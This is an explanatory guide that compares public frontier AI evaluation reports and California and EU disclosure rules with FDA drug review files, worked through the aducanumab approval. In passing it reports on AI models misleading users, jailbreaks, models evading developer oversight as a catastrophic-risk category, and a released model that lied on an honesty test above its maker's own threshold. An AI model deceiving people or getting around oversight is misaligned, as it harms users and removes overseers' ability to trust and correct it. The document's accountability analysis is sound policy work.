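# Public reports on frontier AI evaluations compared with FDA drug review documents

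## What is being compared, and why

The companies that build the most capable AI models, and the British and American government institutes that test them, publish reports on how they tested the models and what risks they found. Most of the evidence behind these reports stays private, including test questions, transcripts of the models' behaviour and details of their safeguards. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has long handled a similar problem. Drug companies give it large amounts of confidential trial data, and when it approves a new drug, it publishes its reviewers' analysis of that data.

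This comparison is meant to help a journalist, a legislative aide or a corporate buyer judge how much public scrutiny a new AI report allows. That depends on whether an outsider could follow the reasoning from test to conclusion, check the numbers, and find out whether anyone who saw the evidence disagreed. Outsiders can do much of this with an FDA review, which is a public document based on private evidence. Readers can therefore check an AI report for each feature of an FDA review and mark it as present, partial or absent.

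This is a narrower question than whether the model is safe, because a report's thoroughness does not show whether the model is dangerous.

### Frontier models, evaluations and system cards

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) adds that such models usually cost more to develop, can be used for harm as well as good, and pose risks to whole systems as well as to single users. A law also needs a threshold, and each law sets its own. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency set the threshold using classified tests of a model's hacking ability. A 2026 draft of a federal AI bill would cover only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, whereas the state laws apply a revenue test only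 to an upper tier of "large" developers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A model can easily be "frontier" under one rule and not under another, so it helps to find out early which rule, if any, required the developer to publish.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Testers might check whether the model can break into a computer network, whether it misleads its user when a task goes badly, or whether a determined user can get around its safeguards (a "jailbreak"). A model with better tools, more time or more attempts will often score higher, so a score means little without details of the set-up.

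A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests, safeguards and risk judgments. It grew out of the shorter "model card", which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019 to record a model's intended uses, performance and limitations. Developers adopted these formats voluntarily and chose what to include. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), compared several of the resulting documents. Meta's card for its first LLaMA model gave the percentage of training data from each source, while the card for LLaMA 2 described only a "new mix" of public data. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, hardware and training method. These models are old, but the problem NTIA identified is not limited to them. When developers choose what to report, readers cannot tell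 whether a developer withheld a missing detail or never knew it.

### Four kinds of AI report

Developers write both system cards and risk reports. A system card accompanies one release. A risk report is a developer's published argument about how much risk its models pose, based on more than one model or test.

Government evaluation reports come from two institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its American counterpart, in the Commerce Department, began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. In 2026 it took the name on NIST's current web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, though its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2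 that summer still used the more familiar name CAISI. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that affect national security, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models. NIST, its parent agency, also lists joint work with UK AISI.

SB 53, a California law, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model.

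Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI give a safety and security document, called a Model Report, first to the EU AI Office, which supervises such models for the European Commission. The public may get a summary.

### How a drug gets reviewed

The US statute reproduced in Counsel Stack's *New drugs* bars anyone from selling a new drug without an approved application. The company that applies, called the sponsor, tests the drug on animals and then on people. The last stage of trials before the application typically involves several hundred to about 3,000 patients, by the FDA's figures. The sponsor must then submit reports on all its studies, data and analyses, including unfavourable ones. FDA staff take six to ten months to review a complete application, according to the agency's *Step 4*. FDA's *Review Team Responsibilities* assigns the clinical data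 to a medical officer and a statistician, the animal studies to a pharmacologist, and the assessment of how the company makes the drug to chemists and microbiologists. Supervisors within each discipline review their work. Inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated, manipulated or withheld data. The team makes a recommendation, and a senior official decides. If the official approves the drug, the FDA publishes the reviews, memos and letters as an "approval package".

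### A maker's report and a reviewer's report

Both kinds of document start from evidence that the maker produced. A drug's sponsor designs, pays for and runs its trials, much as an AI developer runs most of its own evaluations. The FDA does not test the drug from scratch, but it writes its own review of the evidence and can refuse approval. Most AI reports come from the company that made the model, and in the United States no agency's permission depends on what the company writes.

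Who writes a document affects what readers can learn from it. FDA reviewers often redo the sponsor's analysis. An archived FDA handbook page, *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, gives two examples. A medical reviewer may check the drug's effect in a group of patients that the sponsor never analysed separately, or may dispute which patients should be counted and rerun the test on a different set. The published review can then contain both the sponsor's and the FDA's answers to the same question, so outsiders can compare them. A system card normally contains only the developer's answer. If the developer excluded some failed runs, or underestimated the model's hacking ability because it gave the model poor tools, readers learn of it only if the developer noticed and chose to mention it.

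The power to refuse approval also matters because it makes companies produce evidence and hand it over. Carpenter and Ezell define FDA-style "approval regulation" as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the data to decide whether the firm may proceed. In their account, the testing and the veto support each other. The regulator can insist on particular methods because the firm needs acceptable results to reach the market. The firm runs more tests than it otherwise would because the regulator's standards are probably higher than its own. A company with other drugs in development also has good reason to stay credible with the agency that will review them.

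CAISI and UK AISI publish reviewers' reports on models they did not build, but unlike the FDA, neither can refuse a release. The same holds for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and publishes reviews of developers' risk claims. The June 2026 executive order kept American testing voluntary. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and the White House added a clause stating that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. In *Check Before Launch*, written for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) points out that a developer that dislikes the arrangement can leave it. He also puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, which he considers too little for systematic assessment.

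The order also created a separate track of classified hacking tests, used to decide which models count as "covered". Officials may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision for publishing them. CAISI's public reports may therefore leave out the tests that mattered most to the government.

On June 12, ten days after the order, the US government used separate export control powers to bar all foreign nationals from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. The company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It also wrote that the US government and UK AISI had taken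 part in testing Fable's safeguards before launch.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30. In a letter seen by Reuters, the department listed what Anthropic had agreed to do: look for and fix security risks, cooperate on protocols for present and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). These are commitments about conduct, not findings about what was wrong with the model or what had made it acceptable again.

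Anthropic is not neutral about its own case. But Sexton, who wants mandatory vetting, also complains that the administration never explained its decision. Londoño (2026), who opposes such vetting, makes much the same complaint in *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute. He writes that nobody knows what made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. The episode is a warning to readers of AI reports, because the American government's reviewers had no veto and the government used its veto without publishing a review. An FDA approval package comes from an agency that has both reviewers and the power to refuse approval.

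### Who has proposed the FDA as a model

The idea of regulating AI the way the FDA regulates drugs is older than today's frontier models. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) collects early versions, including Andrew Tutt's article *An FDA for Algorithms* and a piece by Olaf Groth, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell arguing that AI algorithms need trials like those for drugs. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recommended an "FDA-like regulatory regime" to Congress. The same year, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for powerful models, though he did not present the FDA as a template. A 2023 paper on frontier regulation by Markus Anderljung and colleagues listed drug manufacturing among the industries where governments already require licences.

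The proposal reached the White House in May 2026. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order under which new models would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, and the order issued in June was voluntary. Still, in August, Sexton cited medicines as one precedent for mandatory vetting. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Anthropic has also said that the government should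 be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process.

A reader can use FDA documents as a yardstick without deciding whether any of these views on licensing is right. The AI Now Institute takes no position on a new AI agency and calls "an FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor, but it thinks FDA-style documentation requirements would already be a large change. Londoño thinks FDA-style approval is a poor fit for AI, but he still faults the White House for restricting models without the public reasoning and chance of appeal that he would expect from a process set up by Congress.

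### The order of the checks

The place to begin is the yardstick itself, the contents of an FDA review file. Next come the rules in California and the EU, which determine what a developer had to publish and what it volunteered. After that the reader can turn to the AI report in hand, whether a developer or a government institute wrote it, and put five checks to it:

1. Do the statistics let an outsider judge how certain the results are?
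2. Does the report record disagreement among the people who saw the evidence?
3. What did the publisher withhold, and did it mark the gaps?
4. Did outside experts question the evidence in an open hearing, as an FDA advisory committee does when it questions the agency and the sponsor in public and, usually, votes?
5. Can a reader trace the path from the evidence to the decision to release the model?

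## What an FDA review file contains

An FDA approval package contains documents by named specialists and by the managers who have to choose between their views. For example, the FDA published its reviewers' written disagreement in the file on aducanumab, an antibody that Biogen developed for Alzheimer's disease and sold as Aduhelm.

### The duty to publish

The FDA began posting approval packages voluntarily in about 2001, and Congress made this mandatory in 2007, according to the FDA's account at a public workshop on its reviews. Under 21 U.S.C. 355(l), the FDA must post the package within 30 days of approving a drug with a new active ingredient. For other drugs, the 30 days start only when the FDA receives a third request for the package under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The FDA must post one document, the summary review, within 48 hours of approval unless it needs to redact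 parts of it.

The statute also requires the package to include the documents FDA staff wrote during the review, the label the sponsor submitted, and the names of the employees who took part in the decision and agree to be named. The summary review must give the conclusions of every discipline, note disagreements with the sponsor and within the review team, and explain how the agency resolved them.

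Once a scientific review is final, neither the reviewer nor a manager may change it. The FDA's staff manual also requires all reviews to be final when the agency makes its decision. So when a director overrules a statistician's objection, the objection is already in the file and cannot be changed. The FDA's duty to publish does not cover trade secrets or confidential commercial information.

The FDA approved aducanumab on June 7, 2021, and published the senior officials' memos on June 22, according to BioPharma-Reporter's *Insights into FDA's decision to approve Biogen's Aduhelm* (2021). This was well past the 48-hour deadline, but the exception for redacted documents may have applied because the summary review contains a blacked-out phrase. By the end of the month, six review files were online, including the full medical, statistical and clinical pharmacology reviews, according to the blog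 Discoveries in Health Policy (2021).

### Who writes each document

The medical review, or clinical review, is the broadest in scope and assesses whether the drug helps patients enough to justify its harms. Kevin Krudys assessed aducanumab's benefits, according to the summary review (Dunn, 2021), which Billy Dunn, the head of the FDA's Office of Neuroscience, signed with three colleagues. Natalie Branagan and Brian Trummer assessed the drug's safety. The clinical review was nearly 400 pages long, according to Endpoints News' *'Biased and misleading'*.

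In the statistical review, a statistician assesses whether the data support the sponsor's claim after allowing for chance, missing patients and the number of comparisons the sponsor made. Tristan Massie wrote this review, and three of his managers concurred.

Clinical pharmacologists study how the body handles a drug and which dose to use. For Biogen's drug, they accepted the company's proposed dose of 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight every four weeks and gave their own view on whether the drug worked.

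David Hawver reported in the pharmacology and toxicology review that mice given the middle and high doses for 13 weeks had more inflammation, clotting or bleeding in the brain's blood vessels. A six-month study in the same kind of mouse found no clear harm, and he suggested that the animals' ages might explain the difference. Hawver still found the animal data good enough for approval, so someone summarizing the review could easily have left these findings out.

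The product quality review covers whether the company can make the same drug every time. Haoheng Yan's team was satisfied, but listed five points for Biogen to follow up after approval. Inspectors also visited two trial sites and Biogen. They looked especially for changes made to the data after the company had learned which patients received the drug.

Managers then add their own documents. FDA's *NDAs/BLAs/Efficacy Supplements* (2016), the staff manual on approval packages, sets out the chain:

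- The team leader in each discipline signs the specialist's review or, if the two disagree, writes a second review explaining why.
- A cross-discipline team leader writes a review that spans the specialties.
- The division director writes a further review, which normally serves as the summary review.
- When the decision belongs to the office director, one level up, that official writes a memo giving reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the division director and the team.

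Aducanumab's file also includes memos from higher-ranking officials. Peter Stein, who directed the Office of New Drugs, wrote one, and Patrizia Cavazzoni, who directed the FDA's whole drug centre, wrote another.

The last document is the letter to the sponsor. An approval letter comes with the final label and any special safety programme. If the FDA turns the drug down, it sends a "complete response letter", which lists the deficiencies and, where appropriate, what the sponsor would have to do about them. eCFR's *FDA Action on Applications and Abbreviated Applications*, the current regulation, provides for one letter or the other at the end of a review.

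At its workshop, the FDA listed the records that the package leaves out, including emails asking the sponsor for information, draft labels, and the minutes of most meetings. Readers can request these under FOIA. Some of the material on aducanumab came out through Congress instead. In December 2022, House committees released internal FDA records, which House Oversight Committee Democrats host. The records include minutes of a July 2019 working meeting between the FDA and Biogen, and pages from the agency's own review of its dealings with the company.

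### Two trials with conflicting results

Biogen ran two trials of identical design, Studies 301 and 302, each with about 1,640 patients in the early stages of Alzheimer's. Each trial randomly assigned patients to a placebo, a low dose or a high dose for 78 weeks. The main measure was the CDR-SB, an 18-point scale on which a higher score means worse memory and daily functioning. Biogen made the trials large enough to have about a 90% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.5 points.

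The plan included a check about halfway through. An independent committee would estimate the chance that each trial would end with a statistically significant benefit, and would treat the trials as futile if that chance was below 20% for both doses in both trials. The drug failed this check, and Biogen stopped both trials on March 21, 2019. But the calculation used data only up to the previous December, and it assumed that the drug would work about equally well in the two trials. When Biogen analysed everything it had collected up to March 20, one trial was positive. Dunn gives these results, in which a negative difference favours the drug:

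| Trial and dose | Difference from placebo on CDR-SB | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 302, high dose | −0.39 (−22%) | −0.694 to −0.086 | 0.012 |
| Study 302, low dose | −0.26 (−15%) | −0.569 to 0.041 | 0.090 |
| Study 301, high dose | 0.03 (2%) | −0.262 to 0.326 | 0.833 |
| Study 301, low dose | −0.18 (−12%) | −0.469 to 0.110 | 0.225 |

In Study 302, patients on placebo worsened by 1.74 points and patients on the high dose by 1.35. In Study 301, the high dose did no better than placebo. Stopping early also left a lot of data uncollected. Only 877 of the 1,638 patients in Study 302 had a score at week 78, which an outsider can work out because the review prints the number of patients behind each average.

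In both trials aducanumab clearly reduced amyloid plaques, the protein deposits in the brain that define the disease. It also made brain swelling and small bleeds more common. Scans showed one or both in 41% of patients on the 10 mg/kg dose, compared with 10% on placebo. About a quarter of those affected on that dose had symptoms, most often a headache. A smaller early trial, Study 103, found less decline at the highest dose, but Biogen had designed it mainly to test safety and dosing.

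### What the reviewers disagreed about

Krudys recommended approval. He considered Study 302 "exceptionally persuasive" and thought Study 103 supported it. Massie recommended against approval. He thought only the analyses Biogen had specified in advance were valid, and those gave one positive trial and one negative. Both men agreed that Study 301 had failed but disagreed about whether the failure could be explained away.

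One proposed explanation was that Study 301's high-dose group happened, by chance, to include more patients who declined very fast. Nine people in that group declined by eight points or more, compared with four or five in each of the other groups. When the analysts removed all such patients from the data, the high-dose result moved from 2% worse than placebo to 6% better, still far from the 22% in Study 302.

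Another explanation was dosing. Partway through the trials, Biogen raised the high dose for carriers of ApoE ε4, a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's, and the change helped Study 302 more because of when it enrolled patients. Massie answered that non-carriers had been on the full dose from the start but showed less benefit. He added that the low dose had done slightly better than the high dose in Study 301.

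Massie argued that the drug could have looked good in Study 302, the positive trial, because carriers on placebo began to do much worse after the change in dose. Krudys replied that the high dose beat placebo by 0.35 points among patients who enrolled before the change and by 0.38 among those who enrolled after it. If worsening in the placebo group had produced the result, those figures should have been further apart. A director in clinical pharmacology sided with Krudys, but the advisory committee, which heard Massie's argument in public, seemed to find Massie convincing.

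They even disagreed about the error rate. Massie calculated that the chance of at least one false positive across the main tests could reach 9.75% instead of the usual 5%. Krudys answered that Biogen had held the rate to 5% on the primary measure and planned a looser limit for the secondary ones.

The clinical pharmacologists recommended approval too. Their simulations suggested that results like those of the three trials would be extremely unlikely if the drug had no effect. They also found that groups of patients who lost more plaque declined less. Massie objected that the link was not compelling among individual patients. The pharmacologists replied that comparisons between individuals were unreliable because the trials had randomised groups.

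A reader without medical training can see what the dispute was about, who held which view, and how each side answered the other's best argument, though they may not be able to settle the dispute themselves.

### The votes and the decision

The advisory committee met online on November 6, 2020. Its members voted on four questions:

- Does Study 302, viewed without regard to Study 301, give strong evidence that the drug works? One yes, eight no, two uncertain.
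- Does Study 103 give supportive evidence? No yes votes, seven no, four uncertain.
- Is there strong evidence that the drug affects the biology of the disease? Five yes, none no, six uncertain.
- Given everything, is it reasonable to treat Study 302 as the primary evidence that the drug works? No yes votes, ten no, one uncertain.

After more internal meetings, the FDA's Office of Neuroscience and Office of New Drugs had settled on accelerated approval by the time of a briefing for Cavazzoni on April 26, 2021. For this route, which is for serious diseases, the sponsor must show substantial evidence that the drug changes a "surrogate", such as a lab measure, and that the change is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. Dunn gives each official's position by name. Cavazzoni and four other senior officials supported the plan. Sylva Collins, who directed the Office of Biostatistics,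 dissented and said the evidence was too weak for any type of approval. Another official said only that she understood the arguments for and against.

Study 301 left Dunn unsure whether Biogen had shown a benefit to patients by the normal standard. Stein agreed, calling the data "not sufficiently compelling or persuasive" for standard approval in a memo quoted by BioPharma-Reporter. But the evidence that aducanumab removes plaque was strong, and Dunn lists six reasons to expect that removing plaque would help. They include the inherited mutations in which abnormal amyloid causes Alzheimer's, the link between plaque and decline across groups in the trials, and a similar pattern in six other antibody programmes. Dunn also addresses the objection that the FDA was using the surrogate to rescue a failed trial. He writes that such rescues are usually inappropriate, but that here one large trial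 had shown a clinical benefit. The approval required Biogen to run a new randomised trial to verify that patients benefit.

The weakest part of the process is that the committee never debated the ground on which the FDA approved the drug. Dunn told the November meeting that the agency was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy", according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. On the day of approval, Dunn acknowledged in a letter to the committee's chair, *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (2021), that the meeting had not directly discussed accelerated approval. Members voted on whether the drug affected the biology of the disease, but nobody asked them whether its effect on plaque could justify approval. Most doubted that this effect was related to patients' decline.

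In a letter that June, Cavazzoni wrote that dissenting opinions were to be expected and that such debate "should be celebrated", as MDedge reported. The dissent was public, so critics of the approval could cite the FDA's own statistician.

### The integrated review

Aducanumab's file followed the older format, in which each discipline writes its own review. The FDA had already begun replacing that format in 2019 with the integrated review, a single document written by the whole team. *New Drugs Regulatory Program Modernization* (2019), an FDA notice asking for public comment, explained that review packages could run to hundreds of pages and that some readers struggled to find the basis for a decision. Officials also complained of duplicated work. The integrated review has an executive summary, a joint assessment organised around the main issues, and appendices with the detailed analyses.

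The consumer group Public Citizen strongly objected to replacing the separate reviews with an integrated one. In its *Comments on the Food and Drug Administration's June 27, 2019, Federal Register* (2019), Sidney Wolfe and Michael Carome argued that an integrated review would leave out any concern the team judged too minor to include, as well as details of unpublished trials. They also warned that it could lead to "dangerous groupthink" among the reviewers. They did not object to adding an integrated review to the separate ones.

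Public Citizen then tested the point on Balversa, one of the first drugs with a combined review. In October 2019 it filed a FOIA request for whatever the individual reviewers had written for the joint document. The FDA did not respond, so the group sued. The agency then said it had no such records, and Public Citizen dropped the case. If so, the FDA had hidden nothing, but it also had no separate reviews to compare with the final text.

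At the workshop, the FDA replied to the groupthink charge by saying that the joint assessment should describe meaningful differences of opinion even when the team has resolved them. In the agency's sample outline, each team sets out its perspective, and then the official who signs the decision explains which one he or she accepts. A reviewer who still disagrees about something significant can write a separate review for the appendix. The agency also surveyed directors who had used the format, and five of six agreed that no important information was missing, but the sample was tiny and the directors were judging their own offices' work.

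The FDA's safeguards would probably preserve a record of a dispute as large as the one over aducanumab, but smaller doubts are more likely to be lost. Under the old format, a statistician who disagreed with the medical reviewer only had to finish the assigned review, whereas now the statistician has to object to a shared text. A reader with an integrated review should therefore check the appendices before concluding that everyone agreed.

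### Refused drugs and missing data

The duty to publish a package applies only to approvals. For decades the FDA would not confirm that a company had applied, and the public saw a complete response letter only if the company released it or the FDA later approved the drug. *Toward Greater Transparency at FDA* (Ulrich and Lurie, 2025), a study for the consumer group Center for Science in the Public Interest, describes how this changed in 2025. That July, the FDA put more than 200 of the letters in a public database, though most had already appeared in approval packages. In September it released 89 letters on drugs it had not approved and promised to publish new ones as it issued them.

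The legal basis for disclosure is uncertain because an FDA regulation still bars the agency from revealing that an unapproved application exists unless that fact is already public. Ulrich and Lurie think the FDA should amend the regulation. The secrecy had protected very little. FDA researchers found that companies had themselves announced 97.6% of the applications filed in 2016.

A complete response letter also contains much less than a package, because it gives the agency's objections without the reviews behind them. The statute lets people request a refused drug's safety and effectiveness data in some cases, for example once the company has given up on approval, but the FDA does not have to post the data. Some refusals are not made public at all. When an application is too incomplete to review, the FDA sends the company a "refuse-to-file" letter. Companies disclosed only 15.5% of the 103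 such letters from 2008 to 2017.

The public files on approved drugs also have gaps. The FDA publishes its own analysis but not the sponsor's full trial reports. In 2018 it asked companies to volunteer to have summary portions of those reports published, but only one agreed. By April 2021, Health Canada had released clinical summary data on 73 products and the European Medicines Agency had released data on 147. The FDA also does not routinely post review packages when it approves an old drug for a new use. That gap is relevant to a comparison with AI because developers often update models after release.

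Ulrich and Lurie make 32 recommendations, 17 of which come from a 2017 academic blueprint that the FDA had mostly not carried out. Lurie is a former FDA official, and neither he nor Ulrich is hostile to the agency. They blame a lack of money as well as habit, because someone has to read each document and redact confidential information before the FDA can post it. The agency lost nearly 20% of its staff in the 2025 cuts.

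### A checklist of five features

The FDA's practice at its best has five features to look for in an AI report. It would be unfair to demand that AI reports include what the FDA leaves out. For example, an AI developer should not be rated lower for keeping raw transcripts private, since the FDA does not publish the full trial reports either.

The verdicts depend on what an outsider can check using the published documents. A feature is present if a reader can make the check for the report's main claims about risk. It is partial if the reader can make only part of the check, or can make it for only some of those claims. It is absent if the report contains nothing on the point or only an assurance. A statement such as "Outside experts reviewed our findings" counts as an assurance unless readers can see what the experts wrote.

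| Feature | Present | Partial | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Statistical review | Someone independent of the maker analyses the results and gives sample sizes, margins of error and the analysis plan | Only the maker analyses the results, or some of these details are missing | The report gives scores alone |
| 2. Recorded disagreement | Readers can see each reviewer's conclusion, any objection and the reply to it | The report mentions a disagreement but omits the reasons or the reply | The report speaks with one voice, and readers cannot tell whether anyone objected |
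| 3. Accounted-for redactions | The publisher marks each gap where it falls and gives a reason | The publisher describes in general terms what it withheld | Readers cannot tell whether anything is missing |
| 4. Open hearing | Outside experts question the evidence in public before the decision, on the issue that decides it | Experts publish their advice without a public session, give it after the decision, or address a different issue | No outside expert's questions or advice are public |
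| 5. Reasoned decision | A named decision-maker states the standard, explains how the evidence meets it and deals with contrary evidence | The report gives some reasons but no clear standard, or ignores contrary evidence | The report gives only the outcome |

Four of the five items are "present" in aducanumab's file. Even the blacked-out phrase in the summary review is marked with a code for the legal exemption behind it. The open hearing is only "partial" because the committee met in public and voted but did not consider the ground on which the FDA approved the drug. A complete response letter for a refused drug would rate much lower. It gives the agency's reasons but does not show whether the reviewers agreed.

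## What California and the EU require developers to publish

Neither California nor the EU makes AI developers publish anything as detailed as an FDA review. California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they release a model, but the part about risk can be a summary. The EU's code of practice calls for much more information, but most of it goes to a regulator and is not made public. It helps to know which duties applied before judging a report, because a developer that omits a required item may have broken the law. A developer that publishes its sample sizes is doing more than SB 53 requires.

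### Which developers SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect at the start of 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can pass the threshold by continuing to train an older model. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the risk-related duties apply only to large developers.

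Outsiders can often find or estimate a developer's revenue, but its computing use is harder to determine. Developers do not have to disclose in the public report how much computing they used or whether they count as large. The legislature seems to have anticipated this problem, because from January 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year and consider whether outsiders can verify who falls under them. Until then, the best clue that a developer counts as large is usually the "frontier AI framework" that every large developer must publish. For example, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* names SB 53 as one of the laws it is meant to satisfy.

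The law covers a narrow range of harms. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
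- carry out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition therefore appears to exclude cyberattacks in which a criminal closely directs the model, however much damage they do. It also excludes bias, everyday fraud and harm to individual users. Developers often discuss these topics in system cards, but SB 53 does not require them to.

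### What the transparency report must contain

Every frontier developer must publish its transparency report by the time it deploys the new or modified model. The report must give:

- the developer's website;
- a way for people to contact the developer;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports;
- the kinds of output it can produce, such as text or images;
- its intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use.

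None of these items is about danger, so a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue could comply by publishing a single web page that doesn't mention any safety tests.

A large developer must add summaries of four more things:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carried out under its own framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part;
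- the other steps it took to follow the framework for this model.

The developer can put all of this in a system card, which then counts as the report under the law. A card may be hundreds of pages long, with only a few containing what the statute requires. The law encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed the industry's best practice in these disclosures.

The word "summaries" gives developers a lot of discretion. The statute sets no minimum length and does not mention sample sizes, margins of error, test conditions or disagreement among staff. It requires developers to disclose only the extent of third parties' involvement, so a developer could probably comply by stating that an outside laboratory tested the model for biological risks, without naming the laboratory or publishing its findings.

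California does better than the FDA on timing. The FDA posts its reviews after it approves a drug, whereas California requires developers to publish a report by the day they deploy a model. But under the statute, a developer "deploys" a model only when it lets outsiders use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model does not count. A company can therefore use a model internally for months, or send it to outside testers, before it must publish a report.

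Large developers also have some say over when an updated model needs a new report, because their frameworks must describe how they decide that it has changed enough. Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes a case where users appear to have had access to an unannounced Google model for seven days, while Google pointed to its evaluation of the previous model. Readers may need to check whether the version named in a system card is the one people are using.

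### The framework behind the report

The framework determines which assessments the transparency report has to summarise. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards that follow, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make a model work). The developer decides what to write under each heading, but has to comply with the framework once it has published it. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

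Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, said that companies are free to choose the rules but then have to follow them (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

In August 2025, before the law took effect, xAI published a framework under which it could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. According to Model Republic, xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Model Republic found this unconvincing because losing control of a model is arguably a greater danger when the model acts on its own. Readers could only complain at the time, but a large developer that ignores its own threshold now risks a lawsuit from the state.

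The same rule gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks. A company that promises not to release a model that scores above 50% on a named test can be caught if it does. OpenAI writes that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", a commitment that is much harder to break. Readers can compare the framework with the system card and count how many commitments an outsider could find unmet.

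### False statements and penalties

SB 53 bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. The ban does not specify a kind of document, so on its face it also covers blog posts and interviews. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that leaves out an unfavorable result runs less legal risk than one that denies it, unless the omission makes the rest of what it says misleading.

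Only California's attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty section names only large developers and covers missing or inadequate documents, false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of a developer's own framework. Smaller frontier developers must publish the seven basic items and avoid false statements, but this section sets no penalty if they fail to do so.

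A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue even for a company just above the revenue threshold. The fine alone is unlikely to worry the biggest developers, though a court case could hurt them more through bad publicity and the documents they would have to hand over.

### What goes only to the state

Some assessments are not made public. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, such as having a model write the company's own code. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate to the office. The framework must also address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

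The office must limit access to staff who specifically need the information. The summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law, so a journalist cannot obtain them through a records request, whereas Public Citizen could at least ask the FDA for its reviewers' documents.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. These reports are confidential too, but from January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information on the incidents it has reviewed. The law does not require a public count of the internal-use summaries, and outsiders cannot tell how many the state has received since January 2026 or who sent them.

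### Alleged breaches since January 2026

So far, the public can judge compliance mainly from frameworks and system cards. In February the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework required for models with a high hacking risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the safeguards were needed only when that risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently over extended periods, which it believed the model lacked. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. If so, the clarification appeared in the same document in which OpenAI reported that it had followed the rule.

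OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework in May to serve as the framework that SB 53 requires. It kept the Preparedness Framework for its own, partly different, approach to severe risks. In September the Midas Project alleged at least three violations during the year. According to Nolan and Forlini, the new framework has risk tiers from one to three, but OpenAI gave no tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI instead evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for hacking. The Midas Project points out, however, that the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

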